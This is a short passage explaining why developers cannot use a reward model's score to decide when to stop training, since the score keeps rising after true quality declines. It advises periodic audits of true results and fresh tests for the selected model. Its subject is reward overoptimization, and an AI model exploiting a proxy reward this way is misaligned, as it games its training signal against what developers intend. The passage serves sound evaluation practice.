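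Developers who train on a reward model's score also need to limit training, but they can't use the score to decide when to stop, because it keeps rising after the true result begins to fall. They have to audit the true result at intervals and stop when it no longer improves. Since they use these audits to select a model, they need fresh tests to measure how good that model is.
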